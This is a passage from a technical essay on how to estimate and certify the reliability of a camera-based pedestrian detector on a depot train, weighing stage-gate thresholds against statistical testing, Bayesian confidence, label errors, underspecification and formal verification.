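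| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | Not calculated |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | Not calculated |

Weighting errors by how often each kind of input appears matters most for the digits. The model makes many mistakes on slightly disturbed digits overall, but far fewer on the kinds that appear often, so weighting lowers the estimated error rate. For the Siemens points, weighting raises it, because the errors cluster along the boundary between the two classes, where many inputs fall.

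The narrow bounds need caution. The published table lists a variance of 0.000004 for the Siemens points, but the bound of 0.490% is correct only if that number is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

The ordinary test error for the same points is 1.80%, almost four times the estimate. If the test points came from the operational profile, both figures should measure roughly the same thing. One possible reason for the gap is how the method treats empty cells. It decides the correct answer in each one by a vote among the model's own predictions, so if the model is consistently wrong throughout a cell, the method counts its answers as correct.

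### Images, robots and assumptions

Images have too many pixels to divide the whole input space into cells, so the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compressed each digit into eight numbers and each photograph into 16, and divided this smaller space. They examined only the 170,000 most frequently visited cells for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. The photographs alone took about 43 hours of computing, at 6.74 seconds a cell.

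Dong and colleagues instead examined a random sample of cells and calculated a weighted average. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They also tested a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs.

In both cases, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images to make a model more robust. Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of error for the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, it reduced a standard measure of detection quality from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall. The adversarially trained robot would still have done better at a gate that tested only robustness.

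The method depends on several assumptions, any of which could fail in the depot:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The data follow the operational profile | The recordings cover only one season |
| Everything in a cell has the same correct answer | A crouching worker and a covered toolbox fall in the same cell |
| The model does better than guessing in every cell | It misses everyone in dark blue overalls |
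| Inputs spread evenly within a cell | Rain makes most of the images darker and few of them brighter |
| Errors in the estimates are independent | One gap in the training data affects many cells |

Dong and colleagues accept that independence is hard to justify and that a model may do worse than guessing in some regions. They suggest paying people to label examples from those regions, which requires finding the regions first. For now, the method is more useful for comparing models and directing further tests than for certifying a very low failure rate.

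International standards offer little help yet. An ISO/IEC outline from August 2024 proposed a document on assessing the reliability of AI systems, provisionally numbered PWI 42118. The document is now a planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25570. *Information Technology*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a working draft and gives a project start date of 12 February 2025.

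ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4*, the proposal for new work, defines the task as estimating how long an AI system will operate without failure in a specific context, which is close to the statistical view. It also states that a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. Leaving safety to a separate assessment makes sense, but leaving out correctness is harder to understand, because the depot team cannot count misses unless it knows whether someone was on the track.

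### Unknown profiles, rare hazards and late evidence

Dong and colleagues argue that engineers can build an approximate operational profile for a new product from unlabelled recordings, data from similar products and simulations, and adjust it with expert advice. They are replying to critics who object that nobody knows the profile of a new product. Engineers can keep updating the profile once the system is running. Building one is easier for the depot because trains with drivers already run on the same tracks, though workers may behave differently when they see an empty cab.

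The objection also applies to the other approaches. A miss rate in an index gate is measured on some mixture of test images, and anyone making a safety case has to claim that the evidence represents real use. Statistical testers at least have to state which mixture they used.

Rare hazards are a more serious difficulty. Suppose that once in 50,000 encounters a worker lies under a raised wagon with only his legs on the track, and the detector always misses him. A test of 30,000 encounters has a 55% chance of containing no such case. Even if the test contained one, the detector could still meet its target, because the fault would add only 0.002 percentage points to the overall miss rate. In operation, it would then miss a worker in this position about once every two and a half years.

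Statistical testers can answer that the target limits the total number of misses and that this fault fits within that limit. That answer is unacceptable because the man is less likely to escape than other people. The operator therefore needs a separate target for people who cannot step aside, and staged tests to check it. The team can set that target and design those tests only after someone has identified the hazard, so hazard analysis remains necessary.

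Some safety engineers reject failure probabilities for software because they consider them impossible to establish for design faults and a temptation to self-delusion. Aviation's software guidance also set no numerical targets for software errors, because the available methods did not inspire enough confidence. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it. If the calculation shows, before a system enters service, that there are few grounds for confidence, they regard this as "a benefit, not a defect". They also deny having set a universal limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

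The remaining objection is that statistical evidence arrives too late. Nobody can run the test until the model exists, and by then the team has chosen the network, collected the data and spent much of the budget. A failed test also shows little about what to change. Checks on labels and data balance, by contrast, showed that the depot's night images were missing before anyone had used a test encounter.

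But the test length can be calculated on the first day. Once the operator had set its target of 1 miss in 10,000, a one-line calculation would have shown that the project needed about 30,000 test encounters and that the planned 5,000 were too few. The operator could then have started recording earlier, added a second sensor or set a less demanding target for the camera. Now it has to improve the detector and test it again. The team can't reuse the old 5,000 encounters, because it will have studied the three misses to find out what went wrong. Drivers would have to stay in the cabs for at least another 18 months while the cameras record new encounters.

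## Whether passing every stage adds up to a reliability figure

The depot train met all 19 thresholds at its four gates, but that alone does not justify shortening the 30,000-encounter test, because no formula converts a label error rate of 0.4%, a stability index of 0.01 and a response time of 0.9 seconds into a miss rate. Passes can support a reliability figure only indirectly, and how much they support it depends on how the team obtained them.

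### Averages and minimum scores

A weighted average, which GB/T 45225-2025 supports, can hide a complete failure on one index. Suppose the operator scores each of the 19 indices out of 100, weights them equally and sets a pass mark of 85. In all 40 trials with deliberate equipment faults, the train fails to stop. It scores zero on that index and 100 on the other 18, so its average is 94.7 and it passes.

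Raising the weight of the most important indices helps, but only for a few. With a pass mark of 85, a zero on one index is certain to stop the project only if that index has more than 15% of the total weight. The weights add up to 100%, so at most six indices can exceed 15%. The train could score zero on any one of the other 13 and still pass.

If every index has to meet its own threshold, a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The outcome then depends entirely on the thresholds. At the depot, one threshold was ten times too loose, and passing the other 18 did not correct for that.

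Strict thresholds also cause sound projects to fail. If a sound project has a 98% chance of meeting each of 19 thresholds, and the results are independent, it meets all of them only 68% of the time. A team that sees sound projects fail about one time in three will want to relax the thresholds or repeat the tests.

### Gates that miss the same faults

Suppose each of four gates misses 10% of serious faults. If the gates were independent, one serious fault in 10,000 (0.1⁴) would get past all four. But suppose 5% of serious faults cannot be detected at any gate, and each gate misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each gate still misses 10% overall, but 5% now get past all four, 500 times as many.

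Such faults arise when the gates have something in common. If annotators follow instructions to ignore anyone more than half hidden by a wagon, the training labels omit these people. The annotators who audit the labels follow the same instructions and find no error. The test labels also omit these people, so failing to detect them doesn't count as a miss. Shared software or a shared assessor can have the same effect. An assessor who believes that workers always hear the bell will accept that assumption at every gate.

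Britain's nuclear safety principles try to reduce this overlap. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the principles require a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, preferably by different methods. The depot operator could ask a second team to write its own labelling instructions and record its own encounters. The operator could also plant known faults and count how many get past several gates, though people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

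### Several attempts at one test

The depot's implementation test allows at most five misses in 5,000 encounters. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.2% would miss ten people on average, but it will sometimes be lucky:

| True miss rate | Missed people a year | Chance of passing one test | Chance that at least one of ten such detectors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
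| 0.1% | 20 | 62% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 40 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 0.3% | 60 | 0.3% | 2.8% |

The last column assumes that each detector gets its own independent test. For a miss rate of 0.2%, the calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ = 0.50. Engineers can easily produce ten candidates by repeating the training from different random starting weights. A candidate that passes will have a measured miss rate of at most 0.1%, which is no more than half its true rate.

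The operator can correct for ten attempts by allowing only two misses instead of five. The chance that at least one of ten detectors with a true miss rate of 0.2% passes then falls from 50% to 2.7%. However, a much better detector, with a true miss rate of 0.05%, would pass a single test only 54% of the time instead of 96%. To choose the right limit, the assessors need to know how many models the team has tested, including those it abandoned.

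### When the team reuses the test encounters

Recording another 5,000 encounters takes three months, so a team will want to test every candidate on the same ones. If the team has fixed all ten candidates in advance, this makes a false pass less likely than ten separate tests would. The chance of a false pass stays at 6.7% if the ten detectors miss exactly the same people, because they then pass or fail together, and it moves towards 50% if they miss different people.

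Engineers who see which people the first detector missed can add similar images and change the settings until those misses disappear. The next detector may then do better on these 5,000 encounters without doing better on new ones.

Theoretical guarantees are weak when developers reuse a test set. For k models fixed in advance and n test examples, the largest error in the measured scores grows roughly with √(log k / n), which increases very slowly with k, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the guarantee is exponentially worse in k when each model depends on earlier results, and worthless once there are as many models as test examples.

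*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the number of test examples needed to measure models' error rates. To measure ten models' error rates to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in all ten results, engineers need about 30,000 examples if they fix the models in advance. They need about 300,000 if they choose each model after seeing the previous model's result and use a fresh test set every time.

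In practice, the damage is often much smaller. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far each step changes the weights. They then compared the combination that did best on the validation data with the one that did best on the test data.

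Choosing settings on the test data raised average accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small language task. Both methods led to the same settings in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed. One likely reason is that models trained for the same task make similar mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues.

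This is more reassuring for ranking models than for testing them against a fixed threshold. If every model gains the same small amount, the ranking stays the same, but a model that was just short of the threshold may now pass. Fregonara and colleagues also searched at random, so no attempt made use of earlier results. A team that studies its errors could gain much more. When the researchers trained networks directly on the test images, accuracy reached 100%.

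The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old one for validation. Another remedy, the reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), adds noise to the reported results so that engineers learn little about individual examples.

An even simpler method is for the assessors to report only "pass" or "fail" and never show the team the encounters. Until a detector passes, the team learns only that the previous ones failed, so its sequence of candidates is effectively fixed in advance. The chance of a false pass is then at most the sum of the chances for the individual attempts. With a limit of two misses, ten attempts by detectors with a miss rate of 0.2% have at most a 2.8% chance of producing a false pass.

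### Thresholds chosen to fit the result

A team can also pass by changing the pass threshold instead of the detector. Suppose a pilot model misses eight people in 5,000 encounters, and the project manager sets the threshold at ten misses because it seems realistic. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.2% then has a 58% chance of passing instead of 6.7%.

The team can keep the same threshold but change what counts as a miss. If the assessors agree to ignore half of the misses because the people were hard to see, the same detector passes 62% of the time. The operator therefore has to set both the threshold and the rules for counting misses before anyone sees a result.

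### Passed gates as a starting belief

Even if the team avoids all these problems, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, see no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from a set of precautions. They propose using evidence about the development process to support the claim that the software has no dangerous faults instead. Software without dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long people use it, so a 90% probability that it has none means at least a 90% probability of a whole service life without a dangerous failure.

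DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 26 objectives for level D software and 71 for level A. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that the extra objectives make assessors more confident that the software has no faults, but don't show that it meets a lower failure rate.

The best defence of stage gates is that the passes justify a starting belief, which later tests strengthen or weaken. That belief is not enough without the tests. Suppose that after four gates an assessor is 99% confident that the depot detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues show that the worst case consistent with this belief has a 1% chance that the detector misses everyone. The expected miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 1%, which is 202 people a year. Even limited testing adds a lot, because a short test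 would rule out a detector that misses everyone.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the belief with the test. The assessor assigns a probability θ that the system is free of failures. Otherwise, it fails on each demand with an unknown probability p. After n demands without a failure, the expected probability of failure on the next one is:

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The denominator is the total probability of getting through n demands without a failure. The numerator is the probability that a faulty system gets through them and then fails on the next one. Since nobody knows p, the assessor uses the value that gives the highest result. That value is slightly above 1/n, because a system with a much higher p would almost certainly have failed the test, while one with a much lower p would rarely fail on the next demand.

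For θ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the worst value of p is about 0.000128. The test lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 50% to 22%, and 22% of 0.000128 is 28 in a million. Other starting beliefs give these results:

| Starting probability of a failure-free system | Worst-case expected failures per million demands, after 10,000 without failure | Failure-free demands needed to bring this down to 1 in 10,000 |
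|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | About 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 28 | About 2,800 |
| 0.9 | 4 | About 390 |

An observer who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect 100 failures per million after the same test. A well-founded starting belief of 0.9 therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 25. Both estimates are expected values, which are easier to demonstrate than a failure rate with 95% confidence, the standard behind the depot's figure of 30,000 encounters.

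The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s followed a similar order, though without this formula. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that evidence about development and code analysis supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the main protection system's software. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Extensive statistical testing later supported that figure.

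Rushby and colleagues suggest that confidence in an aircraft can grow in the same way. Flight tests can't cover the life of a whole fleet, but they may justify six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify the next six with a larger fleet.

### Why a learned model needs a different version

Strigini and Povyakalo think developers might achieve fault-free software for inherently simple products. A detector with 7.5 million adjustable weights is not simple, and nobody has a complete specification to prove it correct against. The depot detector has also already missed three people, so it is not fault-free and θ is zero for this model.

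A single failure rules out the possibility that the system is fault-free. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that it also reduces the worst-case probability of surviving future demands to zero, however many successes the assessor has seen. This is because the assessor set no limit on how often a faulty system might fail, so the calculation has to allow for one that nearly always fails.

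One remedy is to ask the assessor for more detailed beliefs, such as separate probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or higher. In one example, the goal is a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands. Reaching it takes 46,861 test demands if there are no failures and 52,320 if there is one. A standard calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 4,602 and 9,229 respectively, so caution about the starting belief makes the test much longer.

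Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, also drop the fault-free assumption. They define θ as the assessor's confidence that the system, though it may occasionally fail, already meets a demanding target failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the usual method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

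For a test without failures, their result is approximately:

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Here p is the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out and ε is the lower target rate. The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. For the depot, p is 1 in 10,000, and a suitable target is 1 in 100,000. At θ = 0.9 the operator needs about 8,300 encounters without a miss, compared with 30,000 in the usual test. At θ = 0.5 it needs about 32,700, so a weak starting belief does not reduce the number of encounters needed.

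Passing the gates is little reason for a high θ here. A detector with a miss rate of 0.02%, twice what the requirement allows, passes the implementation test 99.9% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence against a miss rate that high. If the assessors use the 5,000 encounters to set θ, they can't count them again in n. In the worst case, an assessor who was 90% confident in the 1 in 100,000 target before the test would be less than 0.1% confident after the three misses.

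Zhao and colleagues instead seek confidence in simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The depot's radar could be such a system if it controlled the brakes. Dong and colleagues suggest that their cell-by-cell reliability estimates could also supply a starting belief, though its quality would depend on the assumptions behind them. Salako and Muhammad warn that even a small correlation between test demands can change the result significantly.

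### Whether careful work predicts fewer failures

Aviation has the most encouraging record. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), about the predecessor of DO-178C, reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to a software failure. The paper predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. That software did what its designers had specified. Daniels had found the same pattern in most earlier incidents, where the software correctly followed requirements that turned out to be unsafe.

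The record does not show how much the standard helped. Daniels knew of no public data on the defect rate of level A software, or on how that rate differs at lower levels. He cites Rushby's view that the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism may also have helped.

He also cites Andy German's analysis of software for the C-130J military transport aircraft, which found no significant difference in the number of anomalies between levels A and B. This is weak evidence against the standard. Daniels says in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, that most of that software had not been through the full verification process. Another message in the discussion explains that the counts even included spelling mistakes in documents.

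Software can pass a demanding assessment and still contain faults that tests are unlikely to find. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes applying tools that examine code without running it to systems that already have a safety certificate. The tools produced 2,462 findings in 120,499 lines of code from a widely used industrial control system, and reviewers judged eight of them significant. One was a timing fault that would appear about once in 20 years on a single device, but about every four months across 60 devices.

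As Adams's study of IBM software showed, a count of faults says little about the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield avoid this difficulty with a worst-case limit. If a fault causes failures at rate r, and engineers remove it the first time it does so, the chance that it is still there after time t is e^(−rt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is r × e^(−rt), which is never more than 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. For N initial faults, the limit is:

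N / (e × t)

With ten faults and 100,000 hours of use, the expected failure rate is at most about one failure per 27,000 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield report that the limit appears to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental data. The limit links careful development to reliability, because it is lower when there are fewer initial faults. But engineers can't count the faults in a neural network the way they count coding errors.

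None of this evidence comes from deep learning projects. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a related fault, then comparing the answers with service records. Organisations that use stage gates could make the same comparison by recording how many of the models they passed later failed to meet their requirements. Until they have such records, θ is mostly the assessor's opinion.

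## Whether the indices detect the failures that matter

A detector that meets every threshold on its first attempt, and not by luck, can still fail in a way that no index measured. The failures that go unmeasured depend on the type of index, and extra tests can cover some of them.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can score the same on a test set but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a development process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on examples kept out of training.

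The simplest case is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early data determine only the difference between the two terms. The rate is 0.2 whether β is 0.3 and D is 10, or β is 0.4 and D is 5. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 15%.

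D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep learning. They trained one network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. After checking that the models had nearly equal test scores, they ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. For image classification they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, and 30 of a larger one, BiT. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

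| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Same images, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Same images, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also did little to predict its score on pixelated or otherwise damaged images.

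Similarly, ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. In a language task, 100 models worked out whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy, but they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

Underspecification differs from a fault in the data, which tends to affect every copy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model trained on those images would probably learn the same shortcut, so an assessor could find the problem by examining the data. With underspecification, the data may be fine and only some copies fail, so if the depot team retrains its detector with a new seed and gets the same miss rate, it still has to repeat the tests in rain and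 glare.

These networks are old, but more recent work in medical imaging also finds differences between seeds. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected published standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points between copies. They simulated comparisons between two methods, using a standard deviation of one point for each. Even with unlimited test images, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, so a method that leads by one point would have about a 24% chance of being worse.

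The depot team faced this problem at the design gate, where it compared three candidate networks. If it trained each network only once, the winner may have come out ahead only because of a lucky random seed. Sanchez and colleagues warn that their estimates come from data sets of a few hundred examples and may overstate the effect for larger data sets.

### A second test set made the same way

A test score also depends on details of how people chose the test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process behind ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. They collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid annotators the original instructions, and selected 10,000 images.

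Every model was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best model's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because the uncertainty from sampling 10,000 images is only about one point. The newest models lost less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that researchers had adapted their models to the old test sets over years of use, since the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

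As with reused test encounters, the ranking is more reliable than a comparison with a fixed threshold. Suppose the depot's annotators had discarded ten blurred encounters because they could not agree whether anyone was there. If the detector missed a real person in five of them, it would have eight misses instead of three and would have failed its test. The team therefore has to keep difficult encounters, or at least report how many it discarded and why.

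### What a 1% label error does to a 0.1% threshold

Test labels contain errors too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten common test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and five people checked each flagged label, or each label in a sample for the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for handwritten digits, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for a set of quick drawings. The real rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels the algorithm had not flagged.

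Annotators for object detection can also miss objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four well-known data sets. Experts then counted the visible objects missing from the original labels. The table also gives the average precision, which combines precision and recall, of one detector, YOLOv8-L, under both sets of labels.

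| Data set | Visible objects without an original label | Score with original labels | Score with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 11.1% | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 74.4 | 67.4 |
| KITTI (streets) | 41.5% | 74.7 | 26.7 |

The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled, and many of the missing objects are small or partly hidden. Even so, the fall in the KITTI score suggests that the detector learned to ignore many of the same objects as the annotators.

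At the depot, a 1% label error would affect 50 of the 5,000 test encounters, although the threshold allows only five misses. Depending on the type of error, a perfect detector could fail or a dangerous one could pass:

| Label error | Detector's behaviour | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labels for people who were not there | It finds everyone | 1% (fails) | 0% |
| 50 people without a label | It misses those 50 and three others | 0.06% (passes) | 1.06% |

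In the second case, the train would miss 212 people a year with the same test result as before. The label audit offers little protection. It found errors in 0.4% of the training images, within its 0.5% limit, but the same rate in the test encounters would mean 20 wrong labels.

More careful labelling helps, up to a point. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) collected an average of 48 answers for each box, which took about 125 seconds of work per box. At that rate, 5,000 encounters with one box each would take about 170 hours, which is feasible for the operator. But when they checked 200 images, they estimated that even this process had overlooked about 0.5% of pedestrians, five times the depot's threshold. Automatic tools for finding label errors missed up to 66% of these errors.

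People within 40 metres of a slow train are easier to see than many of KITTI's pedestrians, so the depot's labels may be better. But to confirm a miss rate of 0.1%, the team needs a record of who was there that does not depend on the camera images. It could ask workers to carry location tags while the cameras record.

### Why surviving attacks is only an upper limit

At the implementation gate, the detector found 96.8% of people in adversarial images, above the 95% threshold. But the team had tried only one way of altering each image. True robustness is the share of people the detector would find under every alteration of the permitted size, so another attack could reveal more failures.

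The share of people detected under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true share. If the detector had found only 94% of the people, it would have failed the requirement. A result of 96.8% does not show that it meets the requirement, because the true share could be 90% or lower.

Testing every alteration of an image is impossible. A colour image with n pixels has 3n brightness values, and if each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are 3³ⁿ versions. For a 100-pixel image, that number has 144 digits. Defences against adversarial examples have often failed against stronger tests than their designers tried. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) describes hardening a network against such examples as effective only to a certain degree.

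Random noise is easier to deal with. If the team knows how the noise arises, it can draw a fair sample and estimate how often the detector fails.

### What a mathematical proof establishes

Formal verification replaces the search for failures with a proof that none exist within stated limits. The most common target is local robustness. For a given image x₀ and a distance ε, the tool tries to prove that the model gives every image x the same label as x₀, as long as no brightness value differs by more than ε:

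|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i implies f(x) = f(x₀)

For example, suppose a model reports a person whenever 2a − b is positive, where a and b are two brightness values. In the original image a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, so the result is 1.0. If each value can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is still positive, so the model reports a person under every permitted change.

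Tools calculate similar limits through all the layers of a network. These limits are often wider than the true range because the calculation does not fully account for how values in different parts of the network depend on each other. If the calculated range includes both positive and negative results, the tool can split the problem into smaller ones and repeat the calculation on each. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

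A proof for one image does not apply to other images, and it does not show that the original label was right. If the detector misses a crouching worker, a tool may prove that it will keep missing him under every small change in brightness. Rain or a different posture usually changes the image by far more than ε, the largest change the proof covers.

Some proofs can cover all possible inputs. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) gives aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system whose inputs have clear meanings, so engineers can define the valid values for each. Valid values are hard to define for a single pixel in a photograph of a depot.

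ISO/IEC requires a team that claims stability to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property it expects. The claim has to hold for every input in the range, not just for a set of examples. Two models are comparable only if they do the same task and the team checks the same property over the same range. Otherwise, a supplier could report a higher share of images as proven stable by choosing a smaller ε.

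The standard also covers reachability, or whether a system can get into a dangerous state over several steps. For the depot, this would mean proving that a train starting from a given position cannot hit anyone. That is closer to what the operator wants to know, but it requires a model of how the scene changes as the train moves. For a camera-based detector, the model would also have to predict the images.

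*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on what current tools can do. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The problems included image classifiers and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and can analyse many kinds of layers. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

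The competition allowed at most six hours for each set of related problems, which is 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100. At that rate, checking one image from each of the depot's 5,000 encounters would take up to 12.5 days on one machine. Time is therefore not the main obstacle, provided the tool can handle the detector and reaches an answer for most images.

Suppose a verifier proves that the detector is robust for 80% of the people in the images. Combined with the result of the attack, this would put the true share between 80% and 96.8%, so the team would still not know whether it reaches the 95% threshold. If the threshold is meant to guarantee robustness, an assessor has to count every case that neither the verifier nor the attack resolves as a failure.

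A proof may also apply to a slightly different model from the one on the train, because verification methods often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe counterexamples whose validity depends on how the software rounds. The depot team therefore has to verify the lower-precision version that will run on the train.

### Hazards missing from the first stage

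None of these methods helps with a hazard that nobody has listed. The depot's hazard analysis considered missed people and needless braking. Suppose it overlooked workers who step out from between parked wagons 8 metres in front of the train. The train needs about 12 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector could not prevent a collision.

The hazard would not affect the main index at any gate:

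| Stage | Result | Why the hazard does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 2 of 2 hazards have a numerical target | This hazard is not on the list |
| Design | 14 of 14 requirements have matching data | No requirement mentions people who appear late |
| Implementation | 3 misses in 5,000 encounters | The test counts misses at 15 metres, when nobody is visible yet |
| Operation | 180 of 180 successful approaches to a dummy | The engineers put the dummy in plain view |

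Most of the aviation incidents that Daniels examined also began with unsafe requirements.

In the usual process, which ISO/IEC set out in 2021, the team states its robustness goals, then chooses measures that show whether it has met them. A failed test can lead the team to add a goal, but the team has no test for a goal it hasn't stated.

Once someone notices the hazard, the solution may be simple. The operator could lower the speed limit beside parked wagons, where a better detector would make little difference. At 5 km/h, the train would stop in about four metres.

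### How far extra tests can help

Supporters of stage gates can reply that most of these problems are reasons to add indices rather than abandon them. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that compare subgroups, use data that differ from the training data in a specific way, or change one feature of an image to see whether the output changes. The depot team could report misses separately for crouching workers, try the detector at another depot, and alter the colour of workers' overalls in existing images.

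There is good evidence that such tests reveal weaknesses that ordinary scores miss. They separated the copies of ResNet-50 that had looked identical. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, reports that stress tests have also exposed such differences in medical and language models. It also mentions a check by Hinns and colleagues that compares explanations of the outputs of models from the same development process. If these explanations showed that one copy of the depot detector responded to people's outlines and another to their reflective vests, the team would know to test the second on people in plain overalls.

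Stress tests can also help a team choose between models. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The depot team could train ten copies, keep the one that performs best with rain and crouching workers, and test it on new encounters.

But passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. Among the copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on one type of damaged image had little relation to accuracy on other types, so a detector that performs well in artificial rain still needs a separate test in fog.

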